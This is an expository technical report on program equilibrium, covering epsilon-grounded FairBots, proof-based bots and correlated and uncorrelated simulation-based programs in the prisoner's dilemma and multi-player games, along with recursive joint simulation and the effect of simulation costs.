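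The resulting program inherits properties of the strategy. An opponent program that returns an action against the πBot draws that action from the same probability distribution each time it runs. Suppose that in a repeated game the opponent draws a new action from this distribution every round, while the other player follows π. The first round accounts for a share ε of the expected number of rounds, and in every later round π responds to one draw while the opponent makes another. The πBot likewise plays the opening move with probability ε and otherwise responds to one draw while the real opponent makes another. The expected payoff in the program game therefore equals the average payoff per round in the repeated game.

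So if π guarantees some average payoff per round in the repeated game, the πBot guarantees the same payoff in the program game. The link also limits exploitability, which Oesterheld describes in the AXRP interview as how much more a strategy's opponent can earn than its user. Tit for tat falls behind by at most 5 points over the whole repeated game, for example by cooperating once with a player who always defects. In the program game, ε-grounded FairBot falls behind by at most 5ε, or 0.25 points when ε is 0.05.

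If both players submit πBots, each player's own probabilities match those of the repeated game's last round, but the two programs can be in different rounds. Suppose both strategies in matching pennies start with heads and play tails in every later round. In the repeated game, the coins match every time. In the program game, each program draws separately to decide whether it is in the first round, so with ε = 0.05, one plays heads and the other tails about 9.5% of the time.

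Programs can tolerate mistakes better if they sometimes cooperate in response to a simulated defection. Suppose that, at each call, a program that should return "cooperate" returns "defect" 1% of the time. In a chain of ε-grounded FairBots, the other calls copy the mistake all the way up to the real action. When ε is 0.05, chains average 20 calls, and each program ends up cooperating only about 83% of the time. If both programs instead cooperate with probability 1/4 after a simulated defection, they cooperate about 97% of the time with the same rate of mistakes. Programs that are too generous can be exploited, though. With ε = 0.05 and no mistakes, the programs remain in equilibrium only if they cooperate in response to fewer than about 30% of simulated defections.

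The method works only for strategies that react to nothing except the opponent's last move. Two well-known strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which AXRP discusses, need more information:

- Win-stay, lose-shift repeats the player's own last move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected. The program would have to know its own previous move as well as the opponent's.
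- Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever. The program would have to know every earlier move.

An ε-grounded πBot gets only one action from its simulation. That action may depend on a chain of earlier moves, which the simulation doesn't return. The πBot could run a second simulation to find its own last move, but then every call that didn't stop would start two more. If ε were below 1/2, the calls would multiply faster than they ended.

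### Whether random stopping removes the contradiction

In the prisoner's dilemma, random stopping only has to end the loop of simulations, because the programs already have a consistent outcome. Matching pennies is harder because no pair of definite moves is consistent. The calculation below is original to this report.

Let each player submit a program that flips a fair coin with probability ε to choose heads or tails. Otherwise it simulates the opponent once and makes the best response to the simulated move. The first player wins if the coins match, so the first player's program copies what it sees, while the second player's program does the opposite. Let h₁ and h₂ be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads. Then

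h₁ = ε/2 + (1 − ε)h₂

h₂ = ε/2 + (1 − ε)(1 − h₁).

The only solution to both equations is h₁ = h₂ = 1/2. If h₂ were above 1/2, the first equation would put h₁ above 1/2 too, and the second would then put h₂ below 1/2, a contradiction. Assuming h₂ is below 1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way. So each player shows heads half the time, which is the equilibrium of matching pennies.

These two programs are also a program equilibrium among programs that finish. If the second player switches to a program that shows heads more than half the time, the first player's simulations produce heads more often, so the first player's program shows heads more often too. The coins then match more often, and the second player loses more often. Showing tails more often fails for the same reason. If the first player switches to a program that favours one side, the second player's program favours the other,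 and the first player loses more often.

The contradiction disappears because each program's forecast of its opponent can now be wrong. Each program gets the result of one simulated run, but the opponent makes new random draws when it plays the real game, so its real move can differ from the simulated one.

This way of playing also has an advantage over flipping a coin, which wins half the time against any opponent. With ε = 0.05, the first player's program also wins half the time against a program that shows heads and tails equally often, but it wins 97.5% of the time against one that always shows heads. Binmore insisted that a rational player should be able to exploit opponents who play badly, and this very simple program does.

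The method does not find the equilibrium of the chase between Holmes and Moriarty. Moriarty's best response is to match Holmes's station, and Holmes's is to choose the other one. A program that responds to one simulated move therefore treats the game like matching pennies, and each man goes to Dover with probability 1/2. In the equilibrium, Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 3/5 and Holmes with probability 2/5.

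The programs miss the equilibrium because they ignore the size of the payoffs. If Holmes goes to Dover, going there too instead of stopping at Canterbury gains Moriarty 150 points. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury, getting off there too instead of going on to Dover gains Moriarty only 100. A program given one simulated move picks the better response to it, regardless of how much better that response is. The four outcomes are then equally likely, and Moriarty expects 37.5. He could get 40 by submitting a program that ignores Holmes and goes to Dover with probability 3/5, so the original pair of programs is not an equilibrium.

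A πBot with a better response rule can fix this. Both programs use the equilibrium probabilities when they stop without simulating. If the simulated Holmes goes to Dover, Moriarty's program goes there too. If the simulated Holmes gets off at Canterbury, Moriarty's program gets off there with probability 2/3 and goes to Dover with probability 1/3. Holmes's program still chooses the station that the simulated Moriarty doesn't. When the simulated Holmes goes to Dover with probability 2/5, Moriarty goes there with probability 2/5 + 3/5 × 1/3 = 3/5. Holmes's response to a simulated Moriarty with that probability is to go to Dover with probability 2/5. Moriarty's expected payoff is 40, and neither player can do better by switching to another program that finishes.

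The new rule still does well against careless opponents. With ε = 0.05, Moriarty expects 97 against a Holmes who always goes to Dover and about 65 against one who always stops at Canterbury. The fixed probability of 3/5 would give him 40 in both cases.

But the programmer had to solve the game first to get the 1/3 in the rule. Random stopping lets the two programs respond to each other and reach the equilibrium, but it doesn't find the equilibrium from the payoff table. A program could run many simulations to estimate the opponent's probabilities, then use the payoffs to choose its action. If the opponent did the same, each simulation would start many others, and a small ε would not be enough to stop them.

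### Cooperating with programs that always cooperate

Like the FairBot that searches for proofs, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with programs that always cooperate, so its owner gets 3 instead of 5. Daniel Filan raises this as an objection on AXRP. Most things around us aren't strategic, he says, and a player who treated every water bottle as a possible partner would waste many opportunities. In real tournaments, some people also submit naive programs, and a good entry should exploit them.

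Oesterheld replies that the owner of a program that always cooperates may have chosen it at random from the list FairBot₀, FairBot₁, FairBot₂ and so on. FairBot₀ always cooperates, and each later program checks how the opponent treats the one before it. Each program is easy to exploit alone, but a random choice among them is much harder to exploit.

Suppose the owner submits FairBotₖ with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵏ, for k = 0, 1, 2, and so on. If ε = 0.05, the opponent meets FairBot₀ 5% of the time and FairBot₁ 4.75% of the time. An opponent that defects only against FairBot₀ gains 2 points there, or 0.1 on average. But FairBot₁ detects this defection and defects in return, so the opponent gets 0 instead of 3 against FairBot₁, an average loss of about 0.14. The opponent therefore does better to cooperate even with FairBot₀, which it can see is harmless. As with ε-grounded FairBot itself, this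 holds when ε is at most 1/3.

The weight this reply deserves depends on who wrote the other program. Oesterheld would expect such a scheme from someone who has published on program equilibrium, but not from most people who enter a tournament. He guesses that perhaps 30% of tournament programs don't work, and he agrees that entrants facing such a field should mostly try to exploit unconditional cooperators.

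Doing so reliably is difficult. The program would have to find out whether the opponent would still cooperate if the program defected, but the opponent responds to the program's code, and changing the action means changing the code. The program could simulate the opponent against a program that always defects, much as PrudentBot looks for a proof about that case. But this only shows how the opponent treats an unconditional defector, and a test against another program is easy to recognise. The essay *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a tester that simulates its opponent against a program that always cooperates, and cooperates if the opponent does so there. An exploiter can check whether the program it faces responds to its opponent at all. If not, the exploiter cooperates, which passes the test, and then it defects against the tester itself.

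A safer option is to add a line that defects if the opponent's code never reads its input. Such an opponent can't retaliate, so defecting against it has no downside unless its owner chose it at random as part of a plan. Oesterheld finds such checks useful for winning tournaments but unsatisfying as a general solution, since each one detects only one kind of naive program.

Tit for tat also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, and few people consider this a serious flaw. But in a repeated game, a player can test the opponent by defecting in, say, round 20 and seeing how the opponent responds. Players in the program game act only once, so they cannot test each other this way.

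### Long runs

Filan's other objection is that a small ε makes the programs call each other over and over without gaining any new information. Proof search avoids this problem because the length of a proof that two FairBots cooperate doesn't depend on ε.

The equilibrium itself doesn't require long runs. With the payoffs used here, any ε up to 1/3 works, and at 1/3 a chain has an average of only three calls. The reason to choose a smaller ε is to lose less against opponents that defect:

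| ε | Average calls per chain | Chains longer than 100 calls | Payoff to an opponent that always defects | Payoff to ε-grounded FairBot's owner against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | almost none | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.6% | 1.2 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 37% | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 90% | 1.004 | 0.999 |

Lowering ε from 0.05 to 0.01 makes the chains five times as long on average but saves the owner only 0.04 points against a defector. A very small ε is therefore hard to justify when computing time matters.

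Oesterheld agrees that the repeated calls are wasteful and suggests that a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the machine, could detect that both programs are ε-grounded πBots. It could then draw the chain's length directly from its probability distribution instead of making the calls one at a time. It can do this by picking a random number u between 0 and 1, dividing the logarithm of u by the logarithm of 1 − ε, and rounding up. With ε = 0.05 and u = 0.2, the result is 32 calls. The compiler would then take the opening move of the program at the end of the chain and apply the two response rules alternately. For two ε-grounded FairBots, it can return "cooperate" at once, because the opening move is "cooperate" and every response copies it.

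The shortcut works only when the compiler recognises the code, so it doesn't help against an unfamiliar program that takes a long time to run. It also doesn't help an opponent that lacks the compiler. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that simulates its opponent for one second, copies the result if there is one, and otherwise defects. The essay notes that this program can run out of time against ε-grounded FairBot. TimedCopy, which allows 1,000 steps, can also run out.

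How often that happens depends on ε. Suppose TimedCopy's limit allows ε-grounded FairBot ten random draws. With ε = 0.05, there is about a 60% chance that none of the ten ends the chain, in which case TimedCopy defects. If the limit allows 100 draws, TimedCopy defects only about 0.6% of the time. Two copies of TimedCopy always defect, so replacing one of them with a grounded program is a large improvement. A player who expects opponents with short time limits has a reason to choose a larger ε.

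### Playing against programs that search for proofs

If one player submits ε-grounded FairBot and the other submits the FairBot that searches for proofs, they have not agreed on a method, let alone on the text of a program. In the 2022 note, Oesterheld proves that they still cooperate. Let G be the claim that the grounded program cooperates with the proof-based one, and P the claim that the proof-based program cooperates with the grounded one. The proof has four steps:

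1. By the proof-based program's code, if G is provable, then P is true.
2. By the grounded program's code, if P is true, then G is true. The grounded program either cooperates at once or copies the other program's cooperation.
3. So if G is provable, G is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, G is provable. The proof-based program finds a proof and cooperates, and the grounded program cooperates too.

The chain of simulations stays short here because the grounded program runs the proof-based program at most once, and the proof-based program searches for a proof instead of running another program.

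Since ε-grounded FairBot is random, the proof system has to handle probabilities. Oesterheld avoids most of the difficulty by treating the program as deterministic, with an endless string of random bits as an extra input. If ε is 1/32, for example, the program cooperates at once when the first five bits are all zero and otherwise simulates its opponent. The proofs then only have to cover these two cases.

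Critch and colleagues also describe a program that looks for a proof of a weaker claim, that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. When the opponent is ε-grounded FairBot, this claim follows directly from the opponent's code, so the proof doesn't require Löb's theorem and the two programs cooperate. Oesterheld explains these results by comparing play against ε-grounded FairBot to play against a copy of oneself, because ε-grounded FairBot does whatever its opponent does, except that it occasionally cooperates automatically.

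To cooperate, PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. ε-grounded FairBot defects against one only with probability 1 − ε, so Oesterheld modifies PrudentBot to require a proof that this probability is at least some threshold. With ε = 0.05, the two programs cooperate if the threshold is 0.95. If the threshold is 0.99, PrudentBot defects, and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates only in the 5% of cases where it doesn't run a simulation.

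Any two of these four programs form a cooperative equilibrium if the threshold is suitable and ε is small enough given the payoffs. CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, defects against all four.

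## Three or more players, and shared random numbers

In a two-player game, ε-grounded FairBot runs at most one simulation per call. The calls form a chain, and a small chance of stopping at each call is enough to end it. With three players, a program has to run two simulations to predict both of the others. Each of these may run two more, so the calls form a tree, which can grow faster than its branches end.

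### Why independent random stopping fails

Suppose each of three players submits a program that, with probability ε, acts without simulating anyone and otherwise simulates both other players. Each call then makes 2 − 2ε new calls on average. With ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, so the tenth level of simulations contains about 357 calls on average.

A growing average doesn't settle whether the calls ever end, because any particular tree may still die out early. Let f be the probability that a call finishes. It finishes if it stops at once or if both of its simulations finish, so

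f = ε + (1 − ε)f².

This equation has two solutions, f = 1 and f = ε/(1 − ε), and the smaller one is the true probability. Cooper and colleagues show this by following the tree level by level. A call finishes without simulating anything with probability ε, which is less than ε/(1 − ε), and allowing more levels never raises the probability of finishing above ε/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.1, the probability is 10% with no simulations, 10.9% with at most one level and 1/9, or about 11.1%, with any number of levels. Of the calls that finish, 90% are stopped by their first random draw. The three players' programs draw separately, so the probability that all three finish is 1/729.

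With three players, the calls are certain to end only if ε is at least 1/2, and at exactly 1/2 the average number of calls is still infinite. More players require a larger ε, because each call in an n-player game makes (n − 1)(1 − ε) new calls on average, and this average must be at most 1. The minimum ε is 2/3 for four players and 0.9 for eleven. But a program that skips simulation at least half the time can respond to a defection at most half the time, which is often too weak a deterrent.

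### A game in which it matters who defected first

A program could avoid the tree by simulating only one of the other players, chosen at random. This works in some games. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma that Cooper and colleagues describe, each cooperator gives one point to every player, including themselves, and each defector keeps two points instead. Everyone gets 3 if all cooperate, and a lone defector gets 4.

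Suppose each program copies the one player it simulates, and player 1 switches to a program that always defects. Players 2 and 3 then each defect with probability (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), or about 82% when ε = 0.1, because each simulates either player 1 or the other player, who is in the same position. At that ε, player 1 gains one point by defecting but loses about 1.64 points because the others defect. The original programs are an equilibrium for any ε up to 1/3.

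Nobody in this game needs to know who defected first, because a defection hurts all the other players equally. Cooper and colleagues constructed another game in which it matters. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect, which gives only the defector 8 points. Player 1 can do nothing (which counts as cooperating), or can punish player 2 or player 3 by taking 3 points from that player and giving them to the other. Some of the outcomes are:

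| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | 6, 6, 6 |
| Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | 3, 11, 3 |
| Punishes player 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 3, 8, 6 |
| Cooperates | Defects | Defects | 0, 8, 8 |
| Punishes player 2 | Defects | Defects | 0, 5, 11 |
| Punishes player 3 | Defects | Defects | 0, 11, 5 |

If player 2 defects, both other players have to act to bring player 2's score below the 6 points from cooperation. Player 3 has to defect in return, and player 1 has to punish player 2.

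Ignoring ε, suppose player 2 always defects. Player 3's program simulates player 2, sees the defection and defects too. If player 1's program also simulates player 2, it punishes the original defector. If it simulates player 3 instead, it sees a defection and punishes player 3, who was only retaliating. When player 1 simulates each with equal probability, the two punishments cancel out on average, and player 2 gets 8.

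Player 1 can't deter both other players by simulating one of them more often. To deter player 2, it would have to simulate player 2 much more often than player 3, and to deter player 3, it would have to do the reverse.

Players 2 and 3 would each earn 8 if both defected and player 1 did nothing, so they have no reason to prefer the outcome with 6 points each. The game tests which outcomes programs can sustain, whether or not every player prefers them.

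### Stopping everyone at the same point

Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by making all the simulations stop together. Each program receives the other programs' code and two sequences of random numbers between 0 and 1, one shared by all players and one private. Because all the randomness comes in as input, a program that runs another program can choose which random numbers to give it.

Their program, the correlated ε-grounded πBot, works as follows:

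1. Read the shared sequence until the first number below ε. Let T be the number of entries before it.
2. For each t from 1 to T, run every player's program, including this one, on the shared sequence with its first T + 1 − t entries removed. Record the resulting actions as round t.
3. Apply the strategy π to the recorded history and output the action it gives.

The number T is the program's depth. At depth 0 there is no history, so the program plays π's opening move. Removing entries from the front of the sequence brings the stopping number closer to the front, so every simulated program has a lower depth than the program that runs it. In round 1, removing the first T entries leaves a sequence that begins with the stopping number, so all the simulated programs have depth 0 and act immediately. In round T, only one entry is removed, so they have depth T − 1.

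In the game with payoffs of 6, 6 and 6, players 2 and 3 can use a strategy that cooperates until someone defects and then always defects. Player 1's strategy cooperates until someone defects and then punishes whoever defected first. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the shared sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The third number is the first below 0.1, so all three programs compute T = 2.

Each program first simulates all three programs on the sequence beginning 0.04. The simulated copies have depth 0 and make their opening moves, so all three cooperate in round 1. Each program then simulates all three on the sequence beginning 0.35, 0.04. These copies have depth 1, so each simulates round 1, gets three cooperations and cooperates. The real programs then have a history of two cooperative rounds, and they cooperate too.

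Now suppose player 2 submits a program that cooperates at depth 0 and defects at any greater depth. Round 1 is unchanged, but in round 2 player 2 defects while the others cooperate. The real player 1 sees that player 2 defected first and punishes player 2. Players 2 and 3 both defect, and player 2 gets 5 instead of 6. In a longer history, player 3's retaliation would appear one round after player 2's defection, so player 1 could still distinguish the retaliation from the original defection.

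Player 2 could choose to defect only when the depth is 2 or more. With this sequence, the others would not foresee the defection, and player 2 would get 11. But whenever T is 3 or more, the others see player 2 defect in simulation and respond. Player 2's program can't defect only in the real game, because a simulated program at depth 2 receives the same kind of input as a real one.

### When the programs halt, and what they can achieve

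Cooper and colleagues prove that correlated ε-grounded πBots halt against each other with probability 1 if every player's ε is above zero and every strategy π is computable. The players can use different values of ε. The nesting ends because every program's depth, measured using the smallest of these values, is finite with probability 1 and falls with every simulation.

One player can also submit a different kind of program, even one that passes on the shared sequence without removing anything, without preventing the others from halting. This program must never simulate itself, and there must be a fixed limit on how many entries it removes. It can directly start only finitely many simulations, and it must halt whenever those simulations do. A further technical condition excludes random sequences that would otherwise have probability zero.

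The folk theorem for correlated ε-grounded πBots holds for any number of players, but it requires them all to use the same ε. If some lottery over the game's outcomes gives every player an expected payoff strictly above their minimax payoff, then for small enough ε there is a program equilibrium of these πBots with exactly those expected payoffs.

As with the two-player πBot, the proof translates the program game into a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. A program's behaviour at depth 0 is its move in round 1, its behaviour at depth 1 is its move in round 2, and so on. The translation also works for a deviating program, as long as it halts and all the other players use the πBots. A player therefore gains by deviating in the program game only if they would gain from the matching deviation in the repeated game.

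Finally, Cooper and colleagues find suitable strategies for the repeated game using a 1991 result by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin. The result provides a fixed schedule of actions that gives the desired average payoffs. At every point in the schedule, the average over the remaining rounds also stays close to those payoffs. The players follow the schedule until someone departs from it, and then the others hold that player to their minimax payoff.

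The theorem goes beyond Tennenholtz's because the shared sequence lets programs coordinate their actions, as the random bits do in Fortnow's scheme. Unlike Tennenholtz's, these programs ignore differences in code that don't affect behaviour.

### The penalty for private random numbers

Cooper and colleagues make one change to how programs run each other. If a simulated program reads its private random numbers, the program running it receives a special symbol instead of an action. Their equilibrium strategies treat this symbol as a deviation and punish it.

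If programs could see privately randomised actions, each would have to use its own private numbers to simulate them. Player 1 might then see player 2 defect in round 4 while player 3 sees only cooperation, and the two would disagree about whom to punish. They see the same history when the symbol replaces those actions. The rule applies to any program that reads the private numbers, even if they don't affect its action, because no algorithm can always determine whether they do.

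Daniel Filan questions this penalty on AXRP, since a programmer could reasonably think that using private random numbers is their own business. Oesterheld agrees that private randomness does no harm in some games, but it can be dangerous in others. For example, a player might steal one of 20 resources, and the other players can protect the right one only if they know which it will be. But the rule would also apply to a player choosing a password. If the password comes from the shared sequence, everyone can work it out, and the equilibrium has to deter them from using it.

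Punishers may need private randomness too, since a player who could predict the punishment might avoid some of it. The equilibrium allows this because the history already shows who deviated first by the time punishment starts, so later symbols can't cause confusion.

### How many calls the programs make

In the example with T = 2, each real program made three calls at depth 0 and three at depth 1, and each call at depth 1 made three more at depth 0. Counting the real program itself, that is 1 + 3 + 3 × 4 = 16 calls. In general, a program at depth T does everything a program at depth T − 1 does and also runs all n programs at depth T − 1. Each extra level therefore multiplies the number of calls by 1 + n, so a program at depth T needs (1 + n)ᵀ calls.

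With three players and ε = 0.1, T averages 9, and when T is 9, each player's program sets off 262,144 calls. In about 12% of games, T is 20 or more and the number of calls exceeds a trillion. Each extra level multiplies the number of calls by 4, while the probability of reaching it falls by only 10%, so the average number of calls is infinite even though every run ends. With three players who use the same ε, the average is finite only if ε is above 3/4.

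Cooper and colleagues prove a lower bound of 2ᵀ calls, so the expected running time is infinite if at least two programs have an ε below 1/2. They also point out that almost all of the calls are repeats. Every simulation at a given depth uses the same part of the shared sequence, so there are only n different simulations at each depth and at most nT in total. A program that stores and reuses each result runs 27 simulations on average in the example, and 60 when T is 20. The expected running time is then finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε, provided that π doesn't take too long to process a history.

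### Where the shared numbers come from

The newer programs require the players to agree on a source of random numbers, which Oesterheld describes on AXRP as a drawback. The original two-player program doesn't require this. If the players choose different values of ε, the programs still halt, but they no longer correspond exactly to players in one repeated game. If the programs read different random sequences, each simulates a consistent history, but the histories differ from player to player.

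The players may be able to make a shared sequence themselves. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player put a random string of bits in their program's code, much as in Fortnow's scheme, and that the programs combine the strings into a starting value for a random number generator. But finite strings allow only finitely many sequences, so there is a greatest possible depth. A program at that depth could rule out being in a simulation and safely defect. The gain from defecting shrinks as the strings get longer, and working out when to defect would take a great deal of computation, but they leave the details to future work.

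A related construction by DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) also makes the simulations stop together, using a shared device that tracks how deeply they are nested. Cooper and colleagues explain that programs in DiGiovanni and Clifton's setting have direct access to each other's mixed strategies, so one simulation of each opponent is enough. Cooper and colleagues' own programs get only one sampled action at a time, so they need a longer history.

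### Without shared random numbers

The uncorrelated ε-grounded πBot follows the same three steps but uses a private sequence, which it passes to every program it simulates. It halts under similar conditions, and storing results keeps the expected running time finite here too. The difficulty is that the real programs have different sequences and therefore different histories.

Oesterheld illustrates the consequence with a third player, Alice. In the first player's simulations, Alice has defected and the other two are punishing her together. In the second player's simulations, everyone has always cooperated. In the real game, the first player punishes Alice while the second cooperates, a combination neither saw in simulation.

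Cooper and colleagues use a game about three pirates and 30 pieces of gold to show how much damage this can do. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10. If some defect, the first one or two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If at least two do, everyone gets 9 whatever the third pirate does. A lone lawyer can't stop a defector, and costs the pirate who hired him one piece of gold if the other two cooperate.

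With a shared random sequence, the pirates can all cooperate in equilibrium. Their programs hire lawyers if anyone has failed to cooperate in an earlier round. A pirate gains 4 if their first defection happens in the real game and loses 1 if it happens in an earlier, simulated round. The loss is (1 − ε)/ε times as likely as the gain, so defecting doesn't raise a pirate's expected payoff if ε is at most 1/5.

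Without a shared sequence, pirate 1 can exploit the others. Pirate 1's program can look at the random number just after the stopping number and defect if that number is below 3/4. The other programs never remove entries beyond the stopping number, so the number stays the same in all of one program's simulations. In a quarter of cases, pirate 1 therefore cooperates in every round a program simulates, however many it simulates. Pirates 2 and 3 each detect the plan with probability at most 3/4, independently of each other and of pirate 1's actual move.

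If the other two pirates respond by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability at most 9/16, and pirate 1 then gets 9. Otherwise pirate 1 averages 13, getting 14 from defecting three quarters of the time and 10 from cooperating the rest of the time. The overall average is therefore at least 10.75, which is more than 10. If the other two respond by defecting, pirate 1 gets about 10.66, which is also more than 10. Three uncorrelated πBots that always cooperate therefore can't be in equilibrium.

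### Which equilibria remain

As in the pirate example, the equilibria of uncorrelated πBots depend on how the other players can respond to a deviation. If a player deviates with probability q, each of the others can respond with probability of about q, but only independently of each other and of the deviation. Cooper and colleagues prove that, for payoffs from independent mixed strategies, an equilibrium exists if the others have responses that make every such deviation lower the deviator's payoff by an amount at least proportional to q. No equilibrium exists if some deviation is profitable however the others respond.

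The full folk theorem still holds for games with additively separable payoffs, where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. Expected payoffs in these games depend only on how often each player takes each action, not on whether the players coordinate. Any payoffs that independent strategies can produce, and that give every player strictly more than their minimax payoff, are possible in an equilibrium of uncorrelated πBots.

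The game with payoffs of 6, 6 and 6 belongs to this class. If player 2 defects with probability q, player 2 gains 5q. The other two players each respond with probability at least (1 − ε)q, and each response takes three points from player 2, so player 2 loses at least 6(1 − ε)q in total. Defecting therefore lowers player 2's payoff if ε is below 1/6.

The uncorrelated programs also improve on the original πBot in two-player games. In one example, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives double the amount. Player 2 then returns either $4 (generous) or $2 (greedy) and keeps the rest. Uncorrelated πBots can sustain an equilibrium in which player 1 sends the money and player 2 is generous about half the time. Player 2's program is generous in odd rounds and greedy in even ones, so player 1's program can detect a deviation if player 2 is greedy in an odd round. The original πBot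 receives only one action, without its round number, and there is no equilibrium of such programs in which player 1 sends the money and player 2 mixes between the two actions.

If player 2 can keep all $6 or return $4, uncorrelated πBots can't sustain the fair outcome, in which player 1 gets $4 and player 2 gets $2. Player 2 gains $4 by being greedy, but loses only $2 when player 1 responds by keeping the money. If player 2 is greedy a quarter of the time and player 1 responds a quarter of the time, player 2 averages $2.25, more than the fair $2.

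A different pair of programs solves this. Player 2 submits a program that is always fair, and player 1's program simulates it twice with separate random numbers and sends the money only if it is fair both times. If player 2 switches to being greedy a quarter of the time, player 1 sends the money only 9/16 of the time, and player 2 averages about $1.69. Player 1's program can run two simulations because player 2's program runs none.

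### Why simulation can't reach every payoff

The pirates' problem remains even if they may use any program that works by simulation. Cooper and colleagues call a program simulationist if it uses the other programs only by running them, and runs them only against the players' own programs or other simulationist programs. Without the second condition, a program could run its opponent against a third program that compares code, and learn about the opponent's code from the result. The theorem also excludes programs designed to run forever in response to an unwanted action.

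A program's depth, for a given set of random numbers, is the greatest number of levels of simulation that it sets off. A player can submit a program that measures its own depth, deviates if the depth is at least some number d, and otherwise acts as before. Only programs with a depth of at least d + 1 can detect the deviation, because programs with a lower depth only run simulations whose depth is below d.

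Suppose three simulationist programs form an equilibrium in which they always cooperate in the pirate game. Let d be the largest number such that pirate 1's depth is at least d with probability 3/4 or more, and have pirate 1 defect whenever its depth is at least d. The other pirates can't deter this by defecting, since pirate 1 would still get 14 at least three quarters of the time, for an average of more than 10. They have to hire lawyers instead, which works only if both do.

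Even if pirate 3 always notices, pirate 2 must notice with probability at least 3/4 to deter pirate 1, who could gain 4 but risks losing 1. So pirate 2's depth must be at least d + 1 with probability 3/4 or more. But then pirate 2 could defect at those depths, and the same argument requires pirate 1's depth to be at least d + 2 with probability 3/4 or more. This contradicts the choice of d as the largest such number.

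Each pirate would have to look deeper than the other at least three quarters of the time, which is impossible for programs that halt. Tennenholtz's programs can sustain the payoffs of 10 each, so without shared randomness no class of simulationist programs can sustain all the payoffs his theorem covers.

Nobody knows exactly which payoffs simulationist programs can reach. For two players, the negative result leaves open whether such programs can reach the outcomes that exceed the minimax payoffs and meet a strong efficiency condition, under which even small changes by the players, taken one at a time, always leave somebody worse off. Cooper and colleagues sketch programs that might reach these outcomes by taking several samples at each depth and giving the players different distributions of depths, but they don't prove that this works. On AXRP in February 2026, Oesterheld still described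 the general question as open. He also expects that programs that search for proofs could reach every payoff in the folk theorem with shared randomness, but said that no proof has been published.

### Watching one simulation together

Correlated πBots each run their own copy of the same simulated history. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) instead studies players who watch a single simulation together. Before the players act, a device simulates their whole situation and shows them the result. The simulated players have the same device, so they watch another simulation before acting, and so on.

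The regress ends because the device has a probability of 1 − p, for example 1%, of not running each simulation. When a simulation isn't run, the players at that level have to act without seeing anything. The players one level up see those actions and then act, and each level adds its actions to the history until it reaches the real players. Only the real players' actions earn payoffs.

A single simulation with no simulations inside it would not help players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Players who saw one would know they were real and that nobody could respond to what they did, so they would defect regardless of what it showed. With nested simulations, simulated players can see simulations too, so seeing one no longer proves that a player is real.

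Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which each round counts p times as much as the one before. The same strategies give the same expected payoffs in both. To see why, consider a repeated game that continues with probability p after each round. The deepest simulation corresponds to its first round, and the real game to its last. If the first round is number 0, round k is the last with probability pᵏ(1 − p). This is also the weight of round k in the infinitely repeated game, when the weights add up to 1. The expected payoff is therefore the same whether only the last round counts or every round counts in proportion to its chance of being last.

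The folk theorem for repeated games therefore carries over, for any number of players. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose both players cooperate as long as every simulation has shown only cooperation, and otherwise defect. With p = 0.99, a player who has seen only cooperation is real with probability 1%. If the player is real, defecting gets 5. If the player is simulated, the players simulating it see the defection and defect too, so the real players get 1 each. Defecting therefore gets 1.04 on average, compared with 3 for cooperating. For any p of at least 1/2, defecting is no better than cooperating.

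This calculation depends on how likely players should think it is that they are real. Philosophers disagree about how to assign such probabilities when someone can be in the same situation several times without remembering it. Kovarik and colleagues avoid most of this dispute because players act only after seeing how many simulations ran below them, and no two levels of the game have the same number. Under most of the proposed rules, a player who has seen m levels below them should assign probability 1 − p to being real, whatever m is.

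A known limit on the number of simulations would undermine cooperation. Players who saw the maximum number would know that they were real and would defect. Players one level below would foresee this and have no reason to cooperate either. The same reasoning would continue back to the first round, as it does in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times.

The folk theorem also allows unfair equilibria, such as one that forces a player to accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect players to use the device only if all of them do better than they would without it, because each player chooses whether to hand their decision to a program. This condition doesn't determine how they divide the gains.

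The players must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real game. Kovarik and colleagues argue that this is possible in principle for software, because it receives its surroundings as bits, which a simulation can reproduce. In their example, Alice and Bob each want to donate to a charity only if the other does too. They could authorise a third person, Cecile, to run the nested simulations and donate the amounts their programs finally choose. The programs receive only a list of earlier amounts, so they can't detect a simulation. If the programs had to make the donations from Alice's and Bob's bank accounts themselves, Cecile would need to build a replica of the online banking systems that the programs couldn't distinguish from the originals.

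## What simulation costs, and what programs do in practice

The equilibria described so far assume that simulation is free. In practice, computing time costs money, and a program that waits for a simulation may answer too late. Even a tiny charge for each simulation breaks the equilibrium of two ε-grounded FairBots.

### A charge for each simulation

Suppose a player loses c points whenever their program starts a simulation. When two ε-grounded FairBots meet, each simulates with probability 1 − ε, so each player expects 3 − (1 − ε)c points. A player who switches to a program that always cooperates gets the full 3. With ε = 0.05 and c = 0.01, switching gains the player an average of 0.0095 points per game. The gain is 0.19 points if the player also loses c points for each simulation nested inside the first, since an average chain contains 19 simulations.

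Once one player always cooperates, the other does best by always defecting, which earns it 5. The first player should then defect too, and both get 1. Raising ε reduces the penalty for simulating but doesn't remove the problem, because never simulating always carries a smaller penalty than simulating sometimes.

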